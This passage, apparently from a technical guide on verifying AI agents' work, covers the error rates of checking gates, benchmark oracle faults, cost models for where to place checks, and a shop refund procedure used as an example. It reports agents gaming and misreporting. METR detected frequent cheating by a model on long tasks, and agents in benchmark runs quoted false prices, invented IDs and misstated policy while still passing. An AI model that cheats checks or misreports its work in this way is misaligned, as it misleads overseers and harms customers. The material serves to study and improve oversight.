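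Neither 0 nor 23.3% measures how often these gates would accept an agent's real mistakes. The 23.3% may be too high, because the fresh edits targeted a likely weakness. To estimate the real rate, a team needs wrong results from its own agent. Collecting them can take a long time, since an agent that gets a step wrong 5% of the time would produce only about five wrong results in 100 audited runs. Planted errors are therefore a better way to find defects, but audited runs are still needed to estimate how often those defects matter. The team should also set aside some kinds of planted error during repair and use them only to test the repaired gate.

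### An oracle that changed its own evidence

An oracle can also make later checks wrong by changing the state they read. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its oracle resets the database and runs the reference solution to find the expected final state, but doesn't restore the agent's final state afterward. The benchmark's own runner uses the first verdict, which is correct. Chen's harness scored each run again after it had ended, so it read the database left by the reference solution instead of the one left by the agent.

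In 4,320 runs, the harness recorded 4,194 correct databases. Chen repeated the agents' recorded tool calls on clean databases and found only 2,883 correct ones. The overall success rate, which also depends on the agent's reply, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. By Chen's counts, the faulty scoring had passed 1,244 of the 1,491 failed runs, a false accept rate of 83%, and hadn't rejected any successful runs.

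The error also changed which agent ranked first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led with 98.0% under the faulty scoring but fell to third, with about 64%, after the correction. Qwen3.7-Plus then had the highest score, 73.1%, although its lead over Qwen3.8-Max could be due to chance.

A few simple tests would have exposed the problem. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and scoring a run twice should give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged. Under the faulty scoring, an agent that only said goodbye could pass. The shop can test the gate for step 4 the same way, using one order with no refund and one with the correct refund.

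Chen also planted faults in three test oracles to see whether such tests would find them. The tests detected 54 of the 57 faults that could be distinguished from the normal oracle. In the three misses, the oracle hid an internal error, so the test designed to catch this reported that it didn't apply. Chen wrote these faults himself and couldn't apply the full method to a second benchmark, so the detection rate may not hold elsewhere.

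### Reviewed tests that reject correct work

Authors may find it harder to notice that a check is too strict than that it is too lenient. Before their larger experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by reading the gates and trying them on examples. The documentation had mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference may be because authors can document a gap they know about but not a valid result they never imagined.

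Expert review doesn't reliably solve this. Three software experts reviewed each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when OpenAI created the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the audit.

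Of the audited problems, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, which caused many valid solutions to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

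OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it. Neither percentage is the false reject rate, because a faulty test may reject only some correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to developers and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Among these, a review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Both reviews examined only the flagged tasks, so they couldn't find any broken tasks that the filter missed.

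Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct work, while others check too little and can pass an incomplete fix. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. The tests may have been weak, or a model may have guessed what a test required or learned it during training. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. For one task, the model's reasoning included a parameter recalled from the software's release notes.

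A strict check, like an overly strict judge, can increase the share of accepted results that are wrong when the agent keeps trying. With e = 0.3 and α = 0.1, raising β from 0 to 0.9 increases that share from 4% to 30%. The agent may also change correct work to satisfy a faulty test.

Suppose the gate for step 5 accepts only the status "refunded", but the shop's system writes "refund completed". The gate will reject every correct update, and retrying won't help. The shop can find such errors by testing the gate on varied correct results and by having an employee review steps that use up all their attempts.

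### Passing a check without doing the work

Capable agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work it was meant to test. This makes α harder to measure, because a gate that catches accidental errors may still miss a result that the agent has fitted to the check. The problem also affects people who compare AI models.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same harness. The figures R&D World reported show how much the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

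| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how well METR could recognise cheating. That estimate would be too high if METR missed some attempts, and too low if it mistook legitimate work for cheating. Access to the model's raw reasoning may have helped METR recognise cheating, but a company that uses an agent may not have that access. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication.

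The result shows that a passing verdict can be a poor measure of an agent's work, even when experts designed the test. Because METR used long software tasks, the result doesn't show how often an agent would cheat on a refund. A shop can plant errors that meet the wording of an instruction but not its purpose, like those the five agents wrote for Bhardwaj and colleagues. In the shop's random audits, the auditor should judge each result without relying on the gate's verdict.

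## What checks cost and where to place them

A team can't carefully check every step, because some checks cost more than the step itself. It has to decide which steps to check and how often.

### Costs per procedure and costs per run

The shop pays some costs once for each procedure and others every time the agent runs it.

| Cost | When the shop pays | Example from the refund procedure |
|---|---|---|
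| Writing the check | Once per procedure | Someone turns "pay the refund" into a postcondition |
| Maintaining it | When a policy or system changes | The order system renames the status "refunded" |
| Access to evidence | Once to set up, then a query in each run | The gate gets permission to read the payment service's records |
| Tokens and delay | Every run | A language model judges the email |
| Correct work rejected | Every run, in proportion to the false reject rate | The agent repeats a correct update |
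| People's time | Every run that needs a decision or falls in an audit | An employee reads the earlier tickets |

The first three rows matter less the more often the procedure runs. If an engineer spends 16 hours on the checks and the shop handles 300 refunds a day, that time spread over a month of refunds is about 6 seconds each.

Published cost figures mostly cover running a check and leave out the work of preparing it. For example, *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides where to add checks to an agent's workflow. For every new kind of work, the system needs sample runs with the output of each step and the correct final answer, but the paper doesn't report the cost of collecting them. A team should therefore record the hours it spends writing its first few checks.

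### How often to check when a failed step can be rerun

Suppose a procedure has many steps and the agent can redo any of them. Frequent checks cost more, but with rare checks the agent has to redo more work after each error. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best compromise under four assumptions:

- Each step goes wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others.
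- A wrong step makes everything after it wrong.
- A check costs c, measured in units of one step, and never makes a mistake.
- If a check fails, the agent redoes every step since the last check that passed.

Let the harness check every k steps. One attempt at such a segment costs k + c, and all its steps are right with probability (1 − e)^k. The agent therefore needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. Multiplying the two and dividing by k gives the cost per step:

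(1 + c/k)(1 − e)^(−k).

The table applies this to 100 steps, with a check that costs as much as one step.

| Checks | Cost per step, e = 0.01 | Cost per step, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 2.02 | 2.22 |
| After every 3 steps | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| After every 10 steps | 1.22 | 3.15 |
| Only at the end | 2.76 | About 38,000 |

With an error rate of 1% per step, the best interval between checks is nine or ten steps, which are equally efficient. With an error rate of 10%, it is three steps. At that higher rate, checking only at the end is impractical because the agent almost never gets 100 steps right in a row.

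The best interval has a closed form. With λ = −ln(1 − e), it is

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/λ) − c),

rounded up or down to a whole number. When c and e are small, this is close to √(c/e), so a check that costs four times as much should run about half as often. Engineers have long used a similar rule to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. Their interval is longer by a factor of √2, because a crash stops the computation at once and wastes half a segment on average. A wrong step goes unnoticed until the next check, so the agent loses the whole segment.

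Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work and predicted which of the tested intervals would need the least total work. Their predictions of 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, were all correct. With a one-step check after every four steps, they predicted a total of 24.4 steps of work and measured 24.2. But the researchers assigned the amount of work per check themselves, and few real procedures have a check as good as theirs, a program that calculated the right answer.

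The model's error rate also varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, which breaks the first assumption, but the formula still gives limits on the cost. If the chance of an error at each step stays between 1% and 5%, whatever happened before, then checking every ten steps at c = 1 costs between 1.22 and 1.84 per step, even if the errors aren't independent.

The fixed amount of work in each check matters more. A query that reads the final state of a database takes the same work after one step as after ten. Having a language model reread everything the agent did takes more work the longer the check is delayed. If the work is purely proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves nothing and the best interval is one step. If a check takes as much work as one step, plus half a step for each step it reads, the best interval at e = 0.01 is eight steps.

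### When the check makes mistakes too

Zhao and colleagues also drop the assumption that checks are perfect. Let α again be the false accept rate and β the false reject rate. If a step must pass t independent checks, the chance that an attempt passes them all is

s = (1 − e)(1 − β)^t + eα^t.

The agent retries after each rejection, so an accepted step costs (1 + tc)/s on average. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is eα^t/s. When t = 1, this is the earlier formula for wrong accepted results.

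A second check lowers the share of accepted results that are wrong only if it passes right results more often than wrong ones, and it also rejects more correct work. In a longer procedure, each step needs more checks to keep the whole procedure reliable, so the number of attempts grows faster than the number of steps. The formula is too optimistic when the checks share a blind spot, as two sessions of the same model often do, because the second check then costs money but misses the same errors. Zhao and colleagues found that their model's mistakes as a checker depended on which answer it was checking.

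Combining a light check with a heavy one can be better than using either alone. Zhao and colleagues work through a procedure of 1,020 steps in which 5% of attempts are wrong. The light check takes a fifth as much work as a step, passes 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones. The heavy check takes as much work as two steps and makes no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Cost per step | Wrong results at the end |
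|---|---|---|
| Expensive check every 5 steps | 1.81 | None |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 | At most a 5% chance of any |
| One cheap check on every step, expensive check every 51 steps | 1.41 | None |

The cheap check catches most errors before they spread, so the expensive one rarely fails and can run much less often.

### Steps that can't be rerun

All these results depend on being able to restart a failed segment from the last good state. In the refund procedure, with six steps, an error rate of 1% and c = 1, a single check at the end requires the least work. It averages 1.24 units of work per step, compared with 2.02 for checking every step. But if the agent chose the wrong order in step 1, that check would find the mistake after the money had left the shop's account. The agent can repeat the search for the order, but repeating the payment would send a second refund.

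A check after an irreversible step can still report the damage, but only a check before it can prevent the damage. Before step 4, the gate should confirm that:

- the order belongs to this customer and is the one they complained about
- the claim meets the conditions of the policy that a program can test
- the agent is about to pay the price in the order record, to the original card
- the payment service lists no earlier refund for the order

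These preconditions don't replace the earlier postcondition, because the payment can still fail.

Irreversible steps also change what a check is worth. For a step the agent can redo, a late check costs some extra work. For a payment, the relevant figure is the damage D that an undetected error causes. Checking before the step saves money on average if

e(1 − α)D > price of the check + cost of its rejections.

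Suppose 1% of refunds that reach step 4 are wrong, and each wrong one costs the shop 60 euros. A check that catches 90% of them saves an average of 54 cents per refund. The check costs 5 cents to run. It also rejects 5% of correct refunds, and each rejection, right or wrong, takes 3 euros' worth of an employee's time. The total cost is about 23 cents per refund, so the check is worth having. Two thirds of this cost comes from rejecting correct refunds, so making the check more accurate would save more than making it cheaper to run. The check would lose money if a wrong refund cost the shop less than about 25 euros.

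For the whole procedure, this suggests the following plan.

| Step | Can the shop undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the order | Yes, until it pays | Before the payment: match the account, and ask the customer if two orders fit |
| 2. Read earlier tickets | Yes, until it pays | Before the payment: confirm in the log that the agent opened every ticket; an employee reads them for large refunds |
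| 3. Decide under the policy | Yes, until it pays | Before the payment: recalculate the dates |
| 4. Pay the refund | No | Preconditions before, payment record after |
| 5. Update the order record | Yes | Query the record afterwards and retry if it is wrong |
| 6. Email an explanation | No, though it can send a correction | Before sending: check the amount and address in the draft |

The first three steps can share one round of checks because the agent can still redo them easily. Splitting step 6 into writing and sending similarly lets the agent rewrite the draft as often as necessary before sending it.

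### Checks that cost more than the step

Ro and colleagues measured how much latency and cost a single check can add when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answers questions, solves mathematics problems, writes code and calls tools. They added one common method at a time, such as asking a 70-billion-parameter model for criticism, taking a majority of several answers, or having models debate. At worst, a check multiplied latency by 28.9 on instruction-following tasks and cost by 53.2 on coding tasks.

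Most of these methods rewrite or replace an answer, whereas a gate only passes or fails it. More checking didn't always help. On a tool-use benchmark, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.7% when a judge model wrote the majority answer. When the same judge selected one of the existing answers instead, accuracy rose to 71.4%.

Since checking every step this way would be far too expensive, Sherlock looks for the steps where an error does the most harm. Ro and colleagues did this by deliberately breaking one step at a time:

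1. Run a workflow normally and record the final result.
2. Change one step's instruction, remove some of the context it receives, or replace its output with a faulty one. An earlier study of real failures determined how often to use each kind of fault.
3. Run the later steps again and measure how much worse the final result is.
4. Average the loss over many faults to get a score for that step.

Sherlock decides where to place checks based on more than 15,000 runs of over 100 workflows. In those runs, errors in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step came next, since a misread instruction affects everything after it. Among the steps in between, those that combined several inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the others, starting with those that have the most inputs, until it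 reaches its budget. This was more accurate than placing the same number of checks evenly or at random.

A second part of Sherlock learns which method to use for each step. The whole system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows without checks, and its checks cost 26% less than those of a system that searches for good workflows by trial and error.

Sherlock also reduces waiting by letting later steps start while a check is still running. If the check changes the answer significantly, the harness discards the later work and runs it again. This cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. Starting every step early would be dangerous in the refund procedure, because the harness can discard a draft email but not a payment, so it has to wait for running checks to finish before any irreversible step.

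The placement rule is similarly limited because it measures only the damage to the final answer. In the refund procedure, it would favour checking the email over checking the payment. To use the method, the shop would have to deliberately break steps in a test copy of its systems and count wrong payments and records as well as bad emails.

### Checking every action before it runs

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested checks that run before each action takes effect, which is when irreversible steps need them. The tests used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the checked versions, a planner chose a strategy, an actor proposed an action, and a verifier accepted or rejected it. One model played all three roles. A second checked version also gave the verifier the company's policy rules. The table shows the share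 of tasks each version completed.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules | Tokens, compared with no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 2.7–2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.0–2.2 times |

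Token use at least doubled, but task success hardly changed. Some of the extra tokens came from the planner's calls, so the verifier alone added fewer. Token use rose more than the number of model calls, which grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, because each extra message also made later prompts longer.

The verifier might still have been worthwhile if it had prevented harm, but its safety results are hard to reconcile. In GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, it reportedly stopped 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule. Yet nearly every successful retail run broke a rule, usually by using an invented customer or order ID. Sah and colleagues note that the harness let an action through after three consecutive rejections, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 checked runs. The verifier and the later audit may have applied different standards. Both models are also much weaker than current ones, which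 may recover better from a rejection.

Two design lessons don't depend on these figures. First, a harness that runs an action by default after three rejections gives no protection when the action is irreversible, which is when protection matters most. It should hold such actions for a person to review instead. Second, a program could catch invented IDs without a model by checking that each ID in a tool call appeared in an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues recommend this check but didn't test it.

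Much of the token use also depends on how much text the harness sends with each call. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra solve chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the previous answer. Sending the whole history each time took 35,124 input tokens per chain. Sending only the answer that the next problem needed took 3,217, even with a check of each step. The checked version solved all 70 chains, while the full history without checks solved 67. A single call for the whole chain used the fewest tokens, 1,311, and solved 65.

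### Checking only the doubtful steps

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score the actions a coding agent proposes. If an action's score is high enough, the harness runs it. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best one. This improves the agent's choices but doesn't establish whether a step's result is right, so a harness couldn't use it to record the step's status.

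They compared it with other strategies on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two models as the agent.

| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| SWE-Verifier, under 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Every step, untrained small model chooses | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Every step, the agent's own model chooses | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
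| Three complete attempts, the agent's own model chooses | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |

Checking under 4% of steps did at least as well as checking all of them, at about half the cost or less. The gains over no checking are only about 1.7 percentage points, not much more than the reported variation of 0.5 to 1.4 points. The cost figures also leave out the small model, which has to score every action. The DeepSeek result is the more convincing of the two because the small model hadn't trained on that agent's actions.

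Choosing the right steps to check seems to matter more than checking many. In a preliminary experiment with MiniMax, Zou and colleagues compared alternatives only at "closeout" steps, when the agent is finishing a task. These made up 4% of all steps, and the agent solved 76.6% of tasks. With comparisons at every step, it solved 76.0% at nearly twice the cost. Checking at fixed intervals didn't bring the same benefit, so the even spacing in Zhao and colleagues' formula is a poor guide when some steps are much riskier than others.

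### Why the multiples differ so much

The figures run from 1.09 to 53.2, but they measure different things. Sherlock's 53.2 is the worst case for one check on one answer, while the other figures are averages over whole runs. Sherlock's multiple is also high because the model being checked is very cheap compared with the larger model that checks it. The multiple would be much smaller if the larger model checked an agent of its own size.

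The share of steps checked explains much of the remaining difference in cost. If every step costs the same, a share p of steps is checked, and each check costs c times as much as a step, then the whole run costs 1 + pc times as much as it would without checks, ignoring reruns. A check that multiplies the cost of one step by 53.2 has c = 52.2, so using it on 4% of steps would make the run cost about 3.1 times as much.

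The cost figures also depend on what each study counts. *The Verifier Tax* includes a planner, while SWE-Verifier leaves out its small model. A check can also offset some of its cost by reducing the agent's wasted effort. When MiniMax compared alternatives at every step, its runs shortened from 46 steps to 39. The critics described earlier added at most a quarter to the cost of a run, partly because they usually worked once, at the end, and used a cheap model.

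These multiples don't apply to a check like the one on the payment record, which queries a database and uses no model tokens. The main work is writing the check and getting access to the records.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a costly check

When no cheap check is reliable enough, the harness can use one to settle the clear cases and send the rest to a better check. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe a way to learn which cases to send. Their system, OMVV, has several cheap checkers and one expensive oracle that always knows the answer. For each new result, it works as follows:

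1. Choose one cheap checker at random, favouring those that have been accurate and cheap so far.
2. Combine the checker's score with a measure of how many of the model's other answers to the same question agree.
3. Accept the result if the combined score is above an upper threshold, reject it if the score is below a lower one, and ask the oracle if it falls between them.
4. Occasionally ask the oracle about a clear case too.
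5. Use the oracle's answers to adjust the thresholds and the preference among the checkers.

Without the fourth step, a checker that confidently accepts wrong results would never be corrected. When the oracle reveals a wrong result, the system adjusts that checker's upper threshold to bring false accepts towards a chosen limit. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the rates of false accepts and false rejects stay under control over time, even if the questions change. They also report better accuracy at lower cost than any single checker on mathematics, logic and factual questions.

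In the shop, the oracle could be an employee who reads the earlier tickets, although an employee can also make mistakes. Suppose reading them costs 3 euros per refund and a model's opinion costs 1 cent. If the employee checks only the 10% of refunds the model is unsure about and 2% of the clear ones, the average cost is about 36 cents per refund, compared with 3 euros if the employee checked every refund.

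The occasional questions in step 4 don't change a decision the system has already made, so an employee may discover a mistaken payment after the money has gone. The guarantee is about the rate of errors over many refunds, so a few very large mistakes could still get through unless the shop holds large refunds for an employee to check, as suggested earlier.

### Choosing which steps to check

A team can choose its checks based on four properties of each step: how often it goes wrong, how much damage an undetected error does, whether the team can undo the step, and what the step costs to check.

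1. **Find the irreversible steps.** Put a check of the preconditions immediately before each one and a check of the effect after it. If the first check fails or can't decide, the step waits for a person.
2. **Estimate the error rate and the damage.** Random audits give the error rate. To find out how far an error spreads, break steps on purpose in a test copy of the systems.
3. **Compare each check with the damage it prevents.** Include the correct work it rejects and the time people spend on those rejections. If a check costs more than it saves, leave it out and record the step as unverified.
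4. **Decide how often to check the remaining steps.** If steps are about equally risky, the placement formula favours checking every one when a check costs less than about twice the error rate, in units of one step. At an error rate of 1%, that is 2% of the cost of a step, which a database query can easily meet. For more expensive checks, group the steps. If one step is much riskier than the others, put the check right after it.
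5. **Run the cheapest check first.** If a step has to pass several checks, stop at the first rejection. The final verdict is the same, and the expensive checks run less often.
6. **Repeat the estimates when something changes.** A new model may make fewer mistakes but different ones, so the best interval may grow while a check written for the old mistakes catches less.

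## Whether verified steps add up to a finished task

Suppose a gate passes all six steps of the refund procedure. It follows that the shop has settled the customer's complaint, but only if three things are true:

- The steps cover the task, so that a customer for whom every postcondition holds has what they asked for.
- Every verdict is right.
- Every result lasts until the later steps have used it and the run has ended.

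The bounded-loop theorem of Bhardwaj and colleagues guarantees none of these, only a passing verdict for each step.

### A run in which every step passes

Suppose the customer bought two kettles, one for 60 euros 12 days ago and one for 45 euros 20 days ago. They write that "the kettle" arrived cracked, meaning the 60-euro one, but the agent picks the order for the 45-euro one.

| Step | What the gate confirms |
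|---|---|
| 1. Identify the order | The order belongs to the customer's account and contains a kettle |
| 2. Read earlier tickets | The agent opened every ticket |
| 3. Decide under the policy | The purchase was 20 days ago, within the 30-day limit |
| 4. Pay the refund | One new refund of 45 euros exists, to the original card |
| 5. Update the order record | The record of this order shows the refund |
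| 6. Email an explanation | The email went to the customer and contains the amount of 45 euros |

All six statements are true, but the customer is 15 euros short and the shop has recorded a refund for a kettle that works. The expected values in the gates for steps 3 to 6 came from the order the agent chose in step 1, so those steps would pass stricter gates too. The mistake got through at step 1, which is only partly checked.

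Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a similar mistake on τ-bench. A customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The model Kimi-K2-Thinking opened three of the customer's five bookings, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one, and therefore transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the model cancelled nothing, which was the correct outcome.

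### How small errors add up

Checks also make mistakes. In an earlier example, 4.1% of the steps that passed a check were wrong. If a procedure has 20 such steps and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.959²⁰ ≈ 0.43.

For six steps, the chance that all are right is 78%. For the shop to get all 20 steps right 95% of the time, at most 0.26% of accepted steps could be wrong. If the agent still got 30% of its attempts wrong, the check could pass at most 0.6% of wrong results, compared with 10% in the example.

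The multiplication assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, the 4.1% error rate implies only that the chance of getting all 20 steps right is between 18% and 95.9%. It is 18% if no run contains more than one error, and 95.9% if every run with an error gets all 20 steps wrong.

Errors with a shared cause tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose that in 2% of runs the agent misreads the policy in a way that makes every step wrong, and that the remaining errors are independent and bring the total to 4.1% per step. All 20 steps are then right in about 64% of runs, which is more than if all the errors were independent. But the runs that fail contain more errors on average, and a second check that shares the misreading will pass the runs it ruined. An audit of single steps can't show whether errors are independent or share a cause, so a shop that wants to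 know how many refunds are right from start to finish has to audit whole runs.

The error rate may also change during a run. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models an agent that makes more mistakes as its context fills up. In the paper's illustration, an agent reconciling a ledger has an error rate of about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. At these rates, the agent gets all of its first 20 transactions right 57% of the time, compared with 84% if the rate never rose. These rates count errors before any check, but as they rise, a larger share of the results that pass a check are also wrong.

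Anchan and Sen chose those rates for illustration, then measured real ones for one model on a ledger task. Splitting the work among fresh agents keeps each context short but loses information at each handoff, so they measured that loss as well. They used both measurements to predict how often a chain of agents would succeed if each did five steps. The actual success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions at 20, 50 and 100 steps. Multiplying step rates can therefore give a usable forecast, although a test of one model on one task is little evidence that it will work elsewhere.

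### Results that a later step undoes

A correct verdict can stop being true before the run ends. The gate for step 4 confirms that exactly one refund exists. In step 5 the agent sets the order's status to "refunded", which triggers a second refund through an old rule in the shop's software. The gate for step 5 passes because the order's record is correct, but the customer now has 120 euros. The harness would detect the problem only if it read the payment records again after step 5.

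Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Evidence*, studied research agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The agents adapted methods from 30 papers to the company's recommendation system, over several rounds of code changes and experiments. In 26 adaptations a later round beat the first, but in 22 the last round was worse than an earlier one. Chance explains part of this, since the last of several equally good rounds usually won't have the highest score. Even so, a good result in one round is weak evidence about how the system will perform after later rounds.

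### The case for checking only the end

A single check of the final result would avoid many of these problems. The classic argument for this comes from computer networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark considered how to copy a file safely from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and computer B reassembles the file and writes it to its disk. Each step can damage the file.

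One approach is to strengthen every step. The other is to have B read the finished copy back from its disk and calculate a checksum (a short value that depends on the whole file), then compare this with the original's checksum. If they differ, A sends the file again. Checks inside the network can save time, but Saltzer and colleagues point out that the final comparison would be needed even with a perfect network, because a disk or a program at either end could still damage the file.

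"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T. that shows the risk of relying on intermediate checks. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that connect local networks, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The hop checks didn't detect the swaps, which gradually corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

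Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for early checks. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only 37% of the time, and the expected time to send a file grows exponentially with its length. Retrying lost packets along the way solves this, and the retries don't have to be perfect because the final check catches what they miss. This matches the formula for steps that an agent can redo, where checking only at the end took an enormous amount of work for long procedures.

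To apply the argument to agents, the shop has to decide where the "end" is. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, stresses that this is easy to get wrong. In a telephone call, for example, the ends are the people, not the telephones. In the refund procedure, the end is the customer, who knows which kettle broke. A final check that looks up the order number from step 1 would find a correct refund of 45 euros and pass the run.

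Moors also notes that most programs skip the final comparison and rely on checks in the network software, because errors inside a computer are rare and checking for them takes work. Agent developers can't skip the comparison for the same reason, since an agent's steps fail far more often than a computer's memory does.

### What a final check misses

File copying suits the end-to-end argument unusually well. Computer A still has the original, so we know exactly what the copy should contain. Sending the file twice does no harm, and the route the packets take doesn't matter.

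A refund has none of these three advantages. A check at the end can catch a wrong payment only after the money has been sent. It may also fail to show what went wrong, because a wrong amount could come from the wrong order, a misread price or an error at the payment service. And it can miss that the agent reached the correct result in a forbidden way, such as by approving a refund without opening the tickets, when the tickets happen to be harmless.

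Cao and colleagues call this last kind of run a "corrupt success". They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. A successful run counted as clean only if the agent also met six conditions: it followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to do, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes, and answered their questions.

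| Model and tasks | Successful runs | Successful and clean | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In one airline run, Mistral-Large-3 quoted a price difference of $69 for an upgrade without looking up the fare. The customer agreed to pay it, but the agent charged $209. The run passed because the final booking matched the expected one. A gate before the payment could have compared the charge with the amount the customer had accepted.

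These percentages depend on GPT-5's judgement of whether each run met the six conditions. GPT-5 had access to the policy, the transcript and information about the correct solution. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed 124. They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen judgements. So most of the flagged violations are probably real.

But they don't report how many violations GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher. Missed violations matter most for the comparison between models, because GPT-5 was also one of the agents it judged. Jin and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own errors, and if GPT-5 did so here, its violation rate would be understated relative to the other models'. People could check for this bias by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged successes, but not by reviewing only the flagged runs.

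Advani notes that corrupt successes and false successes never overlap, because the final state is right in a corrupt success and wrong in a false success. His finding that judges detect false success poorly therefore doesn't apply directly to corrupt success. GPT-5 could find many corrupt successes by comparing statements in the transcript with the policy and the tool results, without working out the final state.

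The figure of 27 to 78% can also include successes in which the agent skipped no required step, because one false statement is enough to disqualify a run. In the airline tasks, misstatements of policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. In one of these runs, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. A final check that read the agent's messages as well as the database could catch this kind of error, but the evidence of an unapproved charge or an unread ticket is in how the agent reached the result.

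Some runs passed by accident. In one, Mistral promised to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act. The database stayed unchanged, as the benchmark required, so the run got full marks.

### Counting a run only if the agent followed the procedure

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured both the models' answers and the steps they took to reach them. They tested four open-weight models on SOP-Bench, a benchmark of written business procedures with simulated tools, in 15,475 trials across 13 kinds of work. The model either got the whole procedure in its prompt or received one step at a time from a server, which released the next step when the model reported finishing the current one.

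A correct answer counted as "grounded" only if the agent had called at least half of the tools the procedure required. The table leaves out one kind of work because it has too many branches for this measure.

| Model | Followed the procedure: whole prompt | Step by step | Grounded answers: whole prompt | Step by step | Change in all correct answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 |
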